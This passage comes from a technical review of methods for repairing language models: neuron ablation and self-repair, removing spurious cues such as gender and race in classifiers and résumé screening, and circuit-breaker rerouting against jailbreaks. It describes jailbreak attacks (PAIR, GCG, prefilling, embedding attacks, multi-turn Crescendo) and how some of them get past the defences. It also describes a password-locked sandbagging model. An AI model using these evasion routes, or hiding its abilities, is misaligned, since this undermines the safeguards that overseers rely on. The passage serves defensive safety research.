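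The result also depends on the model. Ablating 50 neurons cut F by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Training may also have put the refusal behaviour somewhere other than these neurons. When the researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after its chat training, every weight change large enough to register was in the attention layers. They think this training routes a signal through neurons that already existed. If so, deleting the neurons removes only the last step and leaves the signal in place.

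### Answers that changed, at a price

In a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, ablation changed the content of the answers. The failure was sycophancy, giving in to a user who is wrong. After the model answered a factual question correctly, the user asked whether it was sure and suggested a wrong answer. The intact model gave in on 36.7% of 30 questions. For example, it changed its answer for the number of human chromosomes from 46, which is correct, to 48. After Liu and colleagues ablated 20 neurons, the model never gave in.

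The same neurons also help the model correct users' false claims. When the false claim came in the user's first message, the intact model corrected it in about half of 200 cases, but with ten of the neurons ablated, it corrected none. The researchers think the neurons make the model more likely to dispute whatever it has just read, which is harmful when the model was right but helpful when the user is wrong. Doubling the ten neurons' output raised the correction rate from 52% to 88%.

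A simpler explanation may be that the ablation just makes the model more likely to begin with "Yes", which is the right reply to "Are you sure?" but the wrong one to a false claim. In one of the paper's examples, a user suggests the capital of France is London. The ablated model opens by agreeing, then says the capital is Paris. If this is typical, the model has kept more of its ability to correct people than the score of zero suggests. One way to find out would be to include questions that the model first gets wrong and the user corrects. All 30 questions began with a right answer, so a model that never backs down would get a perfect score.

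### When later layers make up for the loss

Ablation can also have the opposite problem, where deleting a part that contributes a lot to the output hardly changes it. Suppose a model shows some behaviour whenever a score reaches 2. Route A adds 3 to the score and a backup adds 0.5, for a total of 3.5. If nothing else changed, deleting A would leave 0.5 and the behaviour would stop. But if the backup then adds 2.5 instead, the score only falls to 2.5 and the behaviour continues. Judging A by this drop of 1 would underestimate its original contribution of 3.

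McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the direct and total effects of layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. A layer's direct effect is what it adds by itself to the logit of the model's preferred next token. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. The researchers used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers after it.

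This was partly because other attention layers contributed more. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 increased layer 20's contribution. The late MLP layers, which normally push down the score of the preferred token, also pushed it down less when that token had less support. In the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit, close to the two-thirds in the example above. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit to the size of the loss accounts for 92% of the variance in the compensation.

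This model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. Its ability to compensate therefore doesn't fit an earlier theory that models learn to compensate because of dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that parts of a network may sometimes break during ordinary training, which would favor redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect on a finer scale. They ablated single attention heads in several models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B, and used general text instead of factual prompts. Their measure is

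self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head had been adding 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Ablating many of the later-layer heads led to some self-repair, but the amount varied erratically. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and larger than the head's own contribution on another. Someone repairing a model therefore can't apply a standard correction for it.

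Some of the compensation comes from normalization rather than from other components taking over. Before a model produces its output, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If the original divisor was 2% larger than the new one, a 10-point lead of one token's logit over another's would grow by about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider the figure only a rough guide. Zero ablation distorts the length most. For one head in a small Pythia model, it sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even where the head had been raising it too.

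Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that push down the same token, as the late MLP layers did in Chinchilla. A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons restored at least 10% of the direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons compensate varies from prompt to prompt. In a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Also deleting the neurons that compensate on one set of prompts would therefore not be enough.

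The rest of the network does not always compensate. Liu and colleagues added up the separate contributions of their 50 refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B and predicted that deleting them would lower a linear version of F by 38.5. The measured drop was 37.9, so later components compensated for almost none of the loss. The neurons are in the last seven layers, so few components come after them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the drop was 11% larger than predicted, which suggests that the deletion disrupted other parts of the network instead of causing them to compensate.

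How the network can compensate also depends on what is removed. Arditi and colleagues deleted the refusal direction at every layer and every token, so no later component could restore it, and any compensation would have had to use a different direction. The compensation figures come from factual recall and general text, not from refusals or harmful answers, so it is unclear how far they apply to safety repairs.

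### Backups and counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the parts of a network that seem to compensate for a deleted part were already counteracting it, and that deleting it only leaves their effect unopposed rather than making them react to the damage.

The researchers asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. They then gradually moved the main neurons' activations from their values on one statement to their values on the other, rather than deleting the neurons. They call the position on this path the dose, λ. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value from the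 other statement in the pair, and λ = 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither verdict.

A part that switched on only after damage should stay flat at first and then rise. For most of the later parts they tested, the researchers instead found a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is how much the part contributes to the correct verdict, "own" is its contribution at the midpoint, and γ is how strongly it responds to the main neurons. If γ is negative, the part contributes more as their signal weakens, and the researchers call it a counterweight. Of 81 parts, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of the part's range. In GPT-2 Small, the model in which researchers first described backup heads, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach followed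 the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

An ordinary ablation shifts a neuron along this scale by an amount the experimenter did not choose. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so the neutral value is 4. Setting the neuron to zero puts it four units below neutral, while the false statement puts it only one unit below. Zero ablation therefore pushes the neuron four times as far toward "false" as the false statement does, instead of removing its signal. Mean ablation comes closer to neutral on average but can still be far from it on individual pairs. With resampling, the size of the shift depends on which prompt the replacement came from.

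The earlier worked example can be retold with a counterweight. Route A adds 3, a steady route adds 2.5, and the counterweight subtracts 2, for the same total of 3.5. Delete A, and the counterweight has nothing to oppose and drops to zero. The score is 2.5, exactly as it was with a backup. The two cases differ only when the repairer also deletes the part that compensated:

| What the repairer deletes | Score with a backup | Score with a counterweight |
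|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Route A | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| The compensating part | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Both | 0 | 2.5 |

If the part that compensates for A is a backup, the repairer should measure the model again after each deletion and remove any part whose contribution has grown, though each removal risks more side effects. If it is a counterweight, deleting it alongside A achieves nothing, and deleting it alone strengthens the failure. The repairer should instead look for the steady route, which was there before any deletion and is why the behaviour survives.

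Counterweights would also be easier to plan for, because they are part of the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues could roughly rank how strongly parts would respond by comparing the weights through which the main neurons write with those through which each later part reads (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). A repairer could use this to list the parts likely to respond before deleting anything. The dose argument is also a reason to choose the replacement value carefully, since an extreme value can provoke a response that a neutral one would not.

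The evidence doesn't rule out backups. A straight line with a negative slope fits both versions of the example. The backup has own = 2.5 and γ = −2, so it contributes 0.5 at λ = 1 and 2.5 at λ = 0. The counterweight has the same slope but own = 0. The two differ in whether the part opposes the behaviour in the intact model. The researchers report that some of their parts did, while others did nothing until the dose changed. The straight lines are therefore good evidence against a switch that turns on after damage, but weaker evidence that all compensation is released opposition. The experiments also covered only one-word verdicts, and the researchers chose the parts in the four chat models because their output weights favoured or suppressed words for truth or falsity.

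The older results are probably a mixture. The late MLP layers in Chinchilla and the neurons that Rushing and Nanda found oppose the preferred token in the intact model, so they look like counterweights. The attention layer that did more after a deletion could be either kind, and such layers accounted for more of the compensation when McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers. The rescaling of the residual stream is a third effect. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, well below the earlier estimate of 30%, but they swapped a signal for its opposite, which may not shorten the stream as deleting it does.

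Before deleting anything to repair a safety failure, researchers should measure whether each part increases or reduces the failure. Afterwards, they should run the double deletion in the last row of the table. If the failure still persists, another pathway is producing it.

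## Removing a learned association: bias and spurious cues

Deletion has worked best against a milder kind of failure, in which a model relies on an association its task does not need. For example, a classifier that sorts biographies by profession may learn to rely on gender because most nurses in its training data are women. Researchers call gender a spurious cue, or shortcut, in this case because it predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Since the model can do the task without the cue, removing it completely should, in principle, do little harm to performance.

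### Fifty-five features in a biography classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried this on Pythia-70M, a small model with 70 million parameters. They trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly and nothing in the data showed that the classifier should learn profession instead. They chose this worst case partly out of concern that training with human feedback may give the same reward to good behaviour and to behaviour that merely wins the overseer's approval.

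Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. It estimates, for every sparse autoencoder feature, how much setting that feature to zero would change the classifier's confidence in the training label. In this experiment, 67 features mattered enough to keep.
2. A person inspects each of these features, looking at the texts that activate it most and the words whose probability changes without it.
3. The researchers set to zero the features that the person judged irrelevant to the task. There were 55 of them, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
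4. As an option, they retrain the repaired classifier on the same biographies as before.

They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

| Classifier | Correct on profession (%) | Matches gender (%) | Correct on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
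| 55 neurons removed instead | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time, so the removal nearly eliminated the association. The retrained version is the most impressive because it didn't relearn the association from the remaining features, even though gender still predicted every label in the retraining data.

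The test included female professors and male nurses, groups the researchers had not used to find the features. Otherwise it used the same kind of text from the same collection, so the study doesn't show whether the repair would work on different input.

Two of the methods compared with SHIFT do not use localisation. The concept bottleneck, which classifies a biography only by how closely the model's activations match a set of concepts, did somewhat worse than SHIFT. Training on balanced data did about as well as SHIFT with retraining, so someone who has balanced, labelled data has little reason to look inside the model. SHIFT is useful when no such data exist.

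None of the comparisons in the table removes features at random. That matters less here than for the amplified features in Gemma, because random damage would be unlikely to make a classifier better at predicting profession while making it worse at predicting gender. A larger worry is that the autoencoders failed to capture between 1 and 15% of the variance in the activations, and nobody could inspect that remainder for traces of gender.

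### Race and gender in résumé screening

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested much larger models on a more practical task. They gave each model pairs of job applications that differed only in signals of race or gender, such as the candidate's name, and measured the difference in how often the model recommended an interview.

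In a simple version of the test, instructions not to discriminate kept the bias close to zero. The researchers then made the test more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the bias in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed biases of 6 to 9 points. Where bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing Meta's language about diversity from the description left the bias in the commercial models about as large. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

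The repair used a separate, synthetic dataset of short decision scenarios. For race and for gender, the researchers took the difference of means between the two groups, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length one. This gave a direction u for each attribute at every layer. While the model ran, they changed every activation v to

v′ = v − Σ (u · v − b) u

where the sum covers both attributes and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages 1, this edit moves every activation to 2. Zero ablation would move it to 0, which is typical of neither group. In early trials, zero ablation damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers, which fits the earlier argument that the choice of replacement value matters.

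In four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, the edit brought the bias below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. When given no names, the models favoured candidates who listed an alumni network from Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. The edit largely removed this preference too, although the synthetic data did not contain this cue. Scores on MMLU fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points in Mistral and Gemma-2 and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two Gemma-3 models.

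This is stronger evidence of transfer than the biography experiment, because the directions came from invented scenarios and the test used real résumés with added company details. The edit clearly beat the baseline without localisation, a set of four anti-bias prompts. The main results include no comparison with fine-tuning or with the same edit along random directions. Without the random-direction comparison, the edit may have worked only because changing every token at every layer degrades the model's representation of a résumé enough to shrink any difference between two versions of it. The small losses on MMLU make this unlikely for three of the models, though perhaps less so for the smaller Gemma-3.

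Such transfer isn't guaranteed. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan, who used a different method to erase race-related information from two smaller models. The erasure cut the bias by about half but generalised poorly to other prompt templates. The two studies differ in their models, methods and data, so it is hard to tell why only one repair transferred.

### Removing one cue when there are two

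Both studies tested for the associations they had removed. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), warns that such tests show only that a model avoids a known cue, not that it now uses the right features. The model may have switched to another, unidentified cue.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that methods that reduced an image model's reliance on one spurious cue often increased its reliance on another. They tested this with UrbanCars, a dataset they built in which each picture shows a car on a city or country background with an object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The model must classify the car as an urban type, like a sedan, or a country type, like a truck. In training, the background and the object each matched the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both cues were right in 90.25%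 of the pictures and both were wrong in only 0.25%.

Worst-group accuracy, the usual score for this kind of work, can hide the effect because the worst group tends to be the pictures in which both cues mislead. Li and colleagues therefore also scored the pictures in which only the background misleads and the pictures in which only the object does.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simple linear classifier. Each feature counts for or against an answer with a strength s, which depends on the share u of training examples in which it agrees with the right label:

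s = log(u / (1 − u))

A feature that agrees 88% of the time has a strength of about 2, and one that agrees 95% of the time has a strength of about 3. If the features are independent of each other once the label is fixed, the classifier simply adds them up:

score = s of the core feature + s of each remaining cue that points to the right answer − s of each remaining cue that points to the wrong one

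The core feature is the one the task is about, and the classifier is right when the score is above zero. Suppose that in a dataset like UrbanCars, the car has strength 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5.

| Which cue misleads | Score with both cues | Score without the background | Score without either cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Background only | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Object only | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
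| Both | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The original classifier fails only when both cues mislead. Removing the background makes it fail whenever the object misleads, even though the object's strength has not changed. In the pictures it newly gets wrong, the background had happened to indicate the right answer and had outweighed the object. In this model, the effect doesn't require the classifier to learn anything new, so it should also occur when someone deletes a cue from a finished classifier without retraining it.

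Under this rule, removing a cue that points the right way breaks a group exactly when the group's score was above zero but no larger than the cue's strength. Removing a cue always raises the lowest score across all groups, here from −3.5 to −0.5. A partial repair can be enough if the core feature outweighs all the remaining cues combined. If the car had a strength of 2.7 in this example, removing the background alone would make every group's score positive.

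### How well the rule holds in real networks

Alavi tested the rule by training networks on edited images in which the chosen cues no longer matched the label. One test used photographs of birds with two cues, the background and a watermark. Removing the background cue lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and removing the watermark cue lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. These losses were small next to the gains in accuracy on the worst group, which rose from 66.5% to 93.4% or 85.8% with one cue removed, depending on which one, and to 98.2% with both removed.

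The effect was much larger in a network that learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial cues, each stronger than the animal itself. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when the newly removed cue had indicated the correct animal and a remaining cue was misleading. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. One prediction failed for groups whose only misleading cues had already been removed. Further removals should not have affected these groups, but they lost 8.5 points, mostly in pictures where the animal was hard to recognise and the cues had been helping.

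With eight cues, changing any one of them rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A search that counted only changed answers found no cues in three of five runs, while one that measured how far the score moved found all eight. Judging a component by deleting it alone can miss its contribution for the same reason. A search that checks only whether the model refuses or complies could miss a cause if enough others produce the same behavior.

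Existing remedies can also reduce a model's reliance on one spurious cue while increasing its reliance on another. Just Train Twice retrains a model with extra weight on the examples it first got wrong. On UrbanCars, this method closed the gap for misleading backgrounds but widened the gap for misleading objects to 16.4 points.

These results need some caution because Alavi discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs and design the experiments, and that another AI system checked the proofs. Readers can verify the central rule by hand, since it is only a sum of log-odds, but the experiments would benefit from independent replication. The rule also assumes that the repair removes a cue completely. In simulations where only half the training examples were edited, the cues kept some of their strength and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

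There is little comparable evidence for language models. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of how language models use examples in their prompts, lists how several cues influence one another as a question for future research. In Alavi's text task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, searching for the right cues was unnecessary. Training on all 12 available kinds of rewritten sentence gave 64.7% accuracy on a test set built to expose shortcuts, compared with 62.8% for the best method that selected among them and 59.0% for ordinary training. Localisation may add nothing when it is easy to train on every available kind of rewrite.

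The results of the two language-model repairs described above do not rule out a Whac-A-Mole effect. The biography classifier did not return to using gender, but its test could not detect reliance on a third cue. Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender together and did not test age, disability or other protected characteristics, so bias based on one of those could have grown undetected.

### One concept in many layers

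Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether a single cue has a single location in four kinds of image network, each divided into six blocks of layers. They trained two copies of a network side by side, one on clean images and one on images with a cue, and made the copies share some of their blocks. This let them see what happens when one block learns from clean data and its neighbours do not, or the reverse.

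In one experiment, each training picture had a prominent digit in the corner that nearly always matched the picture's category. Training on these marked images raised a ResNet-18's error on clean test images from 4.3% to 25.3%. Keeping one well-chosen block clean while the others learned from the marked images removed 66% of that extra error, and doing the same with the best block in a ConvNeXt network removed 76%. But when only one block learned from the marked images, at most 10% of the extra error appeared in any of the four networks. The attention heads in the roleplay study showed the same asymmetry.

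Earlier blocks mostly made the cue easier for later ones to use, while the last block accounted for most of the loss of the core features. Where the network encoded the cue depended on the dataset and the architecture. It encoded the corner digit mainly in the early and middle blocks, and a link between gender and hair colour in photographs of faces mainly in the second-to-last block. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that remedies aimed at particular layers need to be specific to the dataset and the architecture.

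Their measurements helped predict which blocks would respond to a change in learning rate or to being the only block trained. They did not predict the effect of changing weight decay, another training setting. The result is still more encouraging than what Hase and colleagues found for facts in GPT-J.

This evidence comes from image networks that learned a cue during training, and language models may differ. The successful repairs in language models are still consistent with it, because both located a concept and removed it wherever the search or the edit could reach, rather than in one place. SHIFT draws its features from the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, and the résumé edit acts on every token at every layer.

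Deleting a cue also cannot restore core features that the network never learned or has stopped using. Alavi retrained only the final layer of two networks on edited images. For the bird network, which had already been trained on a large general collection of images, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining every layer. For the cats-and-dogs network, which had been trained only on pictures with cues, it gave 19.0%, compared with 71.3% from retraining every layer. A language model trained on a large amount of ordinary text before it is trained on biographies is more like the bird network, which may be why deletion alone was so effective in the SHIFT experiment.

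Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) intervenes earlier, blocking unwanted directions during training so that the model has to learn the task without them. If later layers neglect the core features because an easier cue is available, blocking that cue from the start should reduce the neglect. It would not by itself prevent a Whac-A-Mole effect, because the model could still learn other, unblocked cues in the training data.

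### Why jailbreaks are a harder case

One can describe a jailbreak in the same terms. The harmfulness of the request is the core feature, which should decide whether the model answers. Spurious cues, such as a roleplay wrapper, the past tense or a resemblance to a programming task, push the model towards answering but should not affect that decision. A repair that removes the model's response to roleplay therefore removes one cue out of an unknown number.

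In the bias studies, nobody searched for the cues that remained after a repair. The researchers chose the combinations of candidates' names and colleges, and a repair succeeded if it handled those combinations. Someone attacking a chat model would search for the combination with the lowest score, and an adaptive attacker would take the repair into account. In the two-cue example, removing the background raises the lowest score from −3.5 to −0.5. This is real progress by the usual measures, but it does not stop an attacker who can choose the object.

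The bias repairs also removed information that the task did not need. A person can judge that a feature for female-associated language is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. The same judgment cannot be made about a feature for roleplay, which a model needs to write fiction well, or one for poisons, which it needs to answer doctors and chemistry students. Even gender is irrelevant only to some tasks, since good medical advice can depend on a patient's sex. An employer could apply the résumé edit only when screening, but a jailbreak defence has to run on every request because nobody knows in advance which ones are attacks.

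## Redirecting harmful representations: circuit breakers

Jailbreaks can rely on many different cues, but they succeed only if the model writes a harmful answer. Representation rerouting therefore targets the harmful answer rather than the cues. Zou and colleagues fine-tune a model so that its activations change direction when it processes a harmful answer. An attacker may still get the model to begin such an answer, but the text should then turn into a refusal or nonsense. The training needs examples of harmful answers but not of jailbreaks.

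### The circuit breaker set and the retain set

The circuit breaker set contains text that the model should become unable to produce. To build it, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, then removed any that closely resembled the test requests. The retain set contains text that the repair should not affect, including ordinary instructional conversations and prompts designed to reveal unnecessary refusals.

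Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed extra care because it already refuses most plain harmful requests. If a training example begins with such a request, the model may process it in a state close to refusal, and rerouting that state could damage the model's ability to refuse. The researchers therefore removed the harmful requests and kept only the answers, which should bring the model's activations closer to those of a jailbroken model. Adding these answer-only examples reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

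They also added refusals to Llama's retain set. Without these refusals, attacks succeeded even less often, at an average rate of 0.6%, but the model scored lower on MT-Bench, which tests how well a model follows instructions in conversation.

### The two losses

The training leaves the original weights as they are and adds low-rank adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices B and A whose product the model adds to an existing weight matrix W:

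W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter (the size used in two later re-implementations) has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Zou and colleagues put adapters in every linear layer from 0 to 20 and measured the losses at layers 10 and 20.

At each step, a harmful text x_s and a retain text x_r pass through both the frozen original model and the model in training. If h is an activation in the original and h′ the corresponding activation in the new model, the losses are

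L_s = ReLU(cos(h(x_s), h′(x_s)))

L_r = ‖h(x_r) − h′(x_r)‖

The cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the original activation for a harmful text is (3, 4).

| New activation | Cosine | Rerouting loss L_s |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| (6, 8), twice as long | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3), slightly turned | 0.96 | 0.96 |
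| (−4, 3), orthogonal | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4), opposed | −1 | 0 |

Because of the ReLU, turning the activation beyond a right angle doesn't lower the loss any further. The loss also doesn't specify which orthogonal direction the activation should take, and a vector of 4,096 numbers has a 4,095-dimensional space of them. It doesn't limit the vector's length either, and this length often increased dramatically in the rerouted models. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes the result as activations far from any the model normally produces, which would explain the nonsense.

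The retain loss also penalizes changes in length. If (3, 4) were an activation from the retain set, doubling its length would give a loss of 5, even though its direction had not changed.

The total loss is c_s L_s + c_r L_r, with weights that change over the T training steps:

c_s = α(1 − t/2T)

c_r = α · t/2T

For Llama, α was 10 and T was 150, so the weights on rerouting and retaining started at about 10 and 0, reached 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and ended at 5 and 5. Training first focuses on disrupting the harmful activations, then puts more weight on limiting the damage elsewhere. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU, although *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* found that its models needed 500 steps.

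Zou and colleagues also tried pushing harmful activations towards a random vector, as an earlier unlearning method called RMU does. This training failed to converge with Llama. With Mistral, it reduced attack success to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for the cosine loss, but lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.5 to 7.1.

### The original results

The researchers tested the rerouted models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. They used a classifier to label the answers and checked its labels by hand. Of the attacks below, PAIR has another language model rewrite the request until it works, and needs only the ability to send prompts. GCG uses the model's weights to search for a string of text to add to the request. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply for it. An input embedding attack uses the weights to optimise the vectors that the model reads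 in place of words, which need not match real words.

| Attack success rate (%) | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Input embedding | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
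| Average of all ten settings | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

General ability hardly changed. The MT-Bench score fell from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama, and the average over six knowledge and reasoning tests fell by at most half a point.

The comparison with the adversarially trained Mistral is the best evidence that rerouting generalises. That model was trained against GCG and resisted it better than the rerouted model did, but nearly half of the prefilling attacks still worked on it. The rerouted model was trained without any attacks and withstood both kinds fairly well. However, the researchers chose the training settings using attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set, so the attacks were not entirely new to them. They claim robustness only for single-turn conversations, and later attackers who adapted to the defence did much better.

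Cygnet, another version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, combines rerouting with other ways of controlling representations. Only the input embedding attack still worked against it, on 7.9% of requests. Cygnet also scored higher than the original Llama on MT-Bench (8.21) and on the knowledge and reasoning tests. Because Cygnet combines several methods, we can't tell how much rerouting contributed to these results.

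The method also worked on image inputs and agents. In a version of Mistral that accepts images, pictures optimised to elicit harmful answers worked for 91.0% of requests before rerouting and 14.3% after. For a Llama agent forced to begin its reply with a function call, compliance with harmful requests fell from 82% to 14%. In both cases the researchers had added harmful examples of the relevant kind to the training data.

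### Whether harmful answers share an internal state

Rerouting relies on the shared-cause hypothesis that harmful answers involve the same internal states whatever the attack. If this is true, rerouting those states should also stop unforeseen attacks. The model writes one token at a time, so the defence has many chances to interrupt an answer.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis using Crescendo, an attack that leads up to a harmful request through a series of innocent-looking questions. They took five conversations in which Crescendo had succeeded against the rerouted Llama. They kept the final harmful answer identical and varied how much of the conversation came before it.

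They then used a classifier that could distinguish activations on the circuit breaker set from those on the retain set with 99.9% accuracy. The more of the conversation they included, the fewer of the answer's tokens it classified as harmful. With the whole conversation included, the activations were closer to those for the benign examples than to those for the harmful ones. The original Llama showed the same trend. So the model's internal states for the same harmful answer can differ depending on the preceding text. The results were nearly identical when the researchers put the whole conversation into a single prompt, which suggests that its content matters more than its division into turns.

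Five conversations is a small sample, and "benign" here means only that the activations resembled those on the retain set. The classifier was also trained only on single-turn examples, so it may have been less reliable on long conversations. This hardly matters for the defence, because the adapters learned what to reroute from the same two sets and could have made the same mistake.

Rerouting does partly transfer to harmful requests written in other forms. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) rewrote 159 harmful requests and their answers with random capital letters and in five other languages. They measured how far rerouting moved the activations for each version. For the version of each request that moved least, the shift was on average 63% as large as for plain English by distance and 49% as large by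 cosine. The activations for these versions seem to partly overlap with those for plain English.

### A mechanism or a region

The argument also assumes that the training examples cover the states that matter. Zou and colleagues tested this by dividing their circuit breaker data into six categories of harm, training a separate model on each, and attacking every model in all six. The Llama models were well protected in the category they had trained on, but their protection in other categories depended largely on how similar the tested harm was to the training harms. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, gave better protection in other categories than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Mistral's protection depended less on whether the tested category matched the training category.

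If every harmful answer passed through one internal state, training on cybercrime alone should have protected Llama against the other harms too. Perhaps the state exists, but examples from a narrow category are too similar for training to isolate it. Or training on broad categories may have worked better because they included more of the harms in the test.

Unlike activation patching, rerouting doesn't try to locate the mechanism that causes harmful answers. The researchers choose the layers in advance, and the rerouting loss acts on the whole activation, including whatever it encodes about topic and grammar. What counts as harmful depends entirely on which texts are in which set. Rerouting therefore changes the model's behaviour in a region of activation space defined by the examples, and this region may or may not coincide with a mechanism for producing harmful answers.

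Published measurements of the rerouting fit this description. When Zou and colleagues gave the rerouted Llama the opening of a harmful reply, its activations were close to the original model's at layer 5, but from layer 10 onwards they were very different. Because the loss had been applied at layer 10, this confirms that the training worked but is little evidence of where the failure originates. In Mistral, a reply that named an illegal drug triggered the rerouting before the model had written anything itself. When the drug's name was spelled out with hyphens, the rerouting still occurred, but only after the model had begun to write, so the defence did not depend on recognising the name immediately.

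Even if the examples cover the usual states, the model may reach the same answer from other states. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied a model that hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and rerouted its activations for prompts without the password. A fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden performance before rerouting and none afterward. Yet with the password, the model's accuracy was still within 0.04 of its original ceiling, and removing the adapters restored the earlier state.

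The removal result is unsurprising, because the original weights were still there beneath the adapters. The password result is more informative, although the researchers had deliberately left that route open. For a chat model, the equivalent of the password would be any prompt that leads to a harmful answer through activations outside the rerouted region. The Crescendo conversations seem to be such prompts.

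### Reading the activations instead of changing them

If a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless text, a developer could also monitor them without changing the model. Zou and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that take the model's activations as input, on the same two sets of examples. They tried a linear probe and a small MLP. When a probe flagged any token of a reply as harmful, the system stopped the reply and substituted a refusal. The researchers set the thresholds so that the system refused about as many ordinary requests as the rerouted models did.

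| Average attack success over five settings (%) | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| Linear probe | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| MLP probe | 14.3 | 6.8 |
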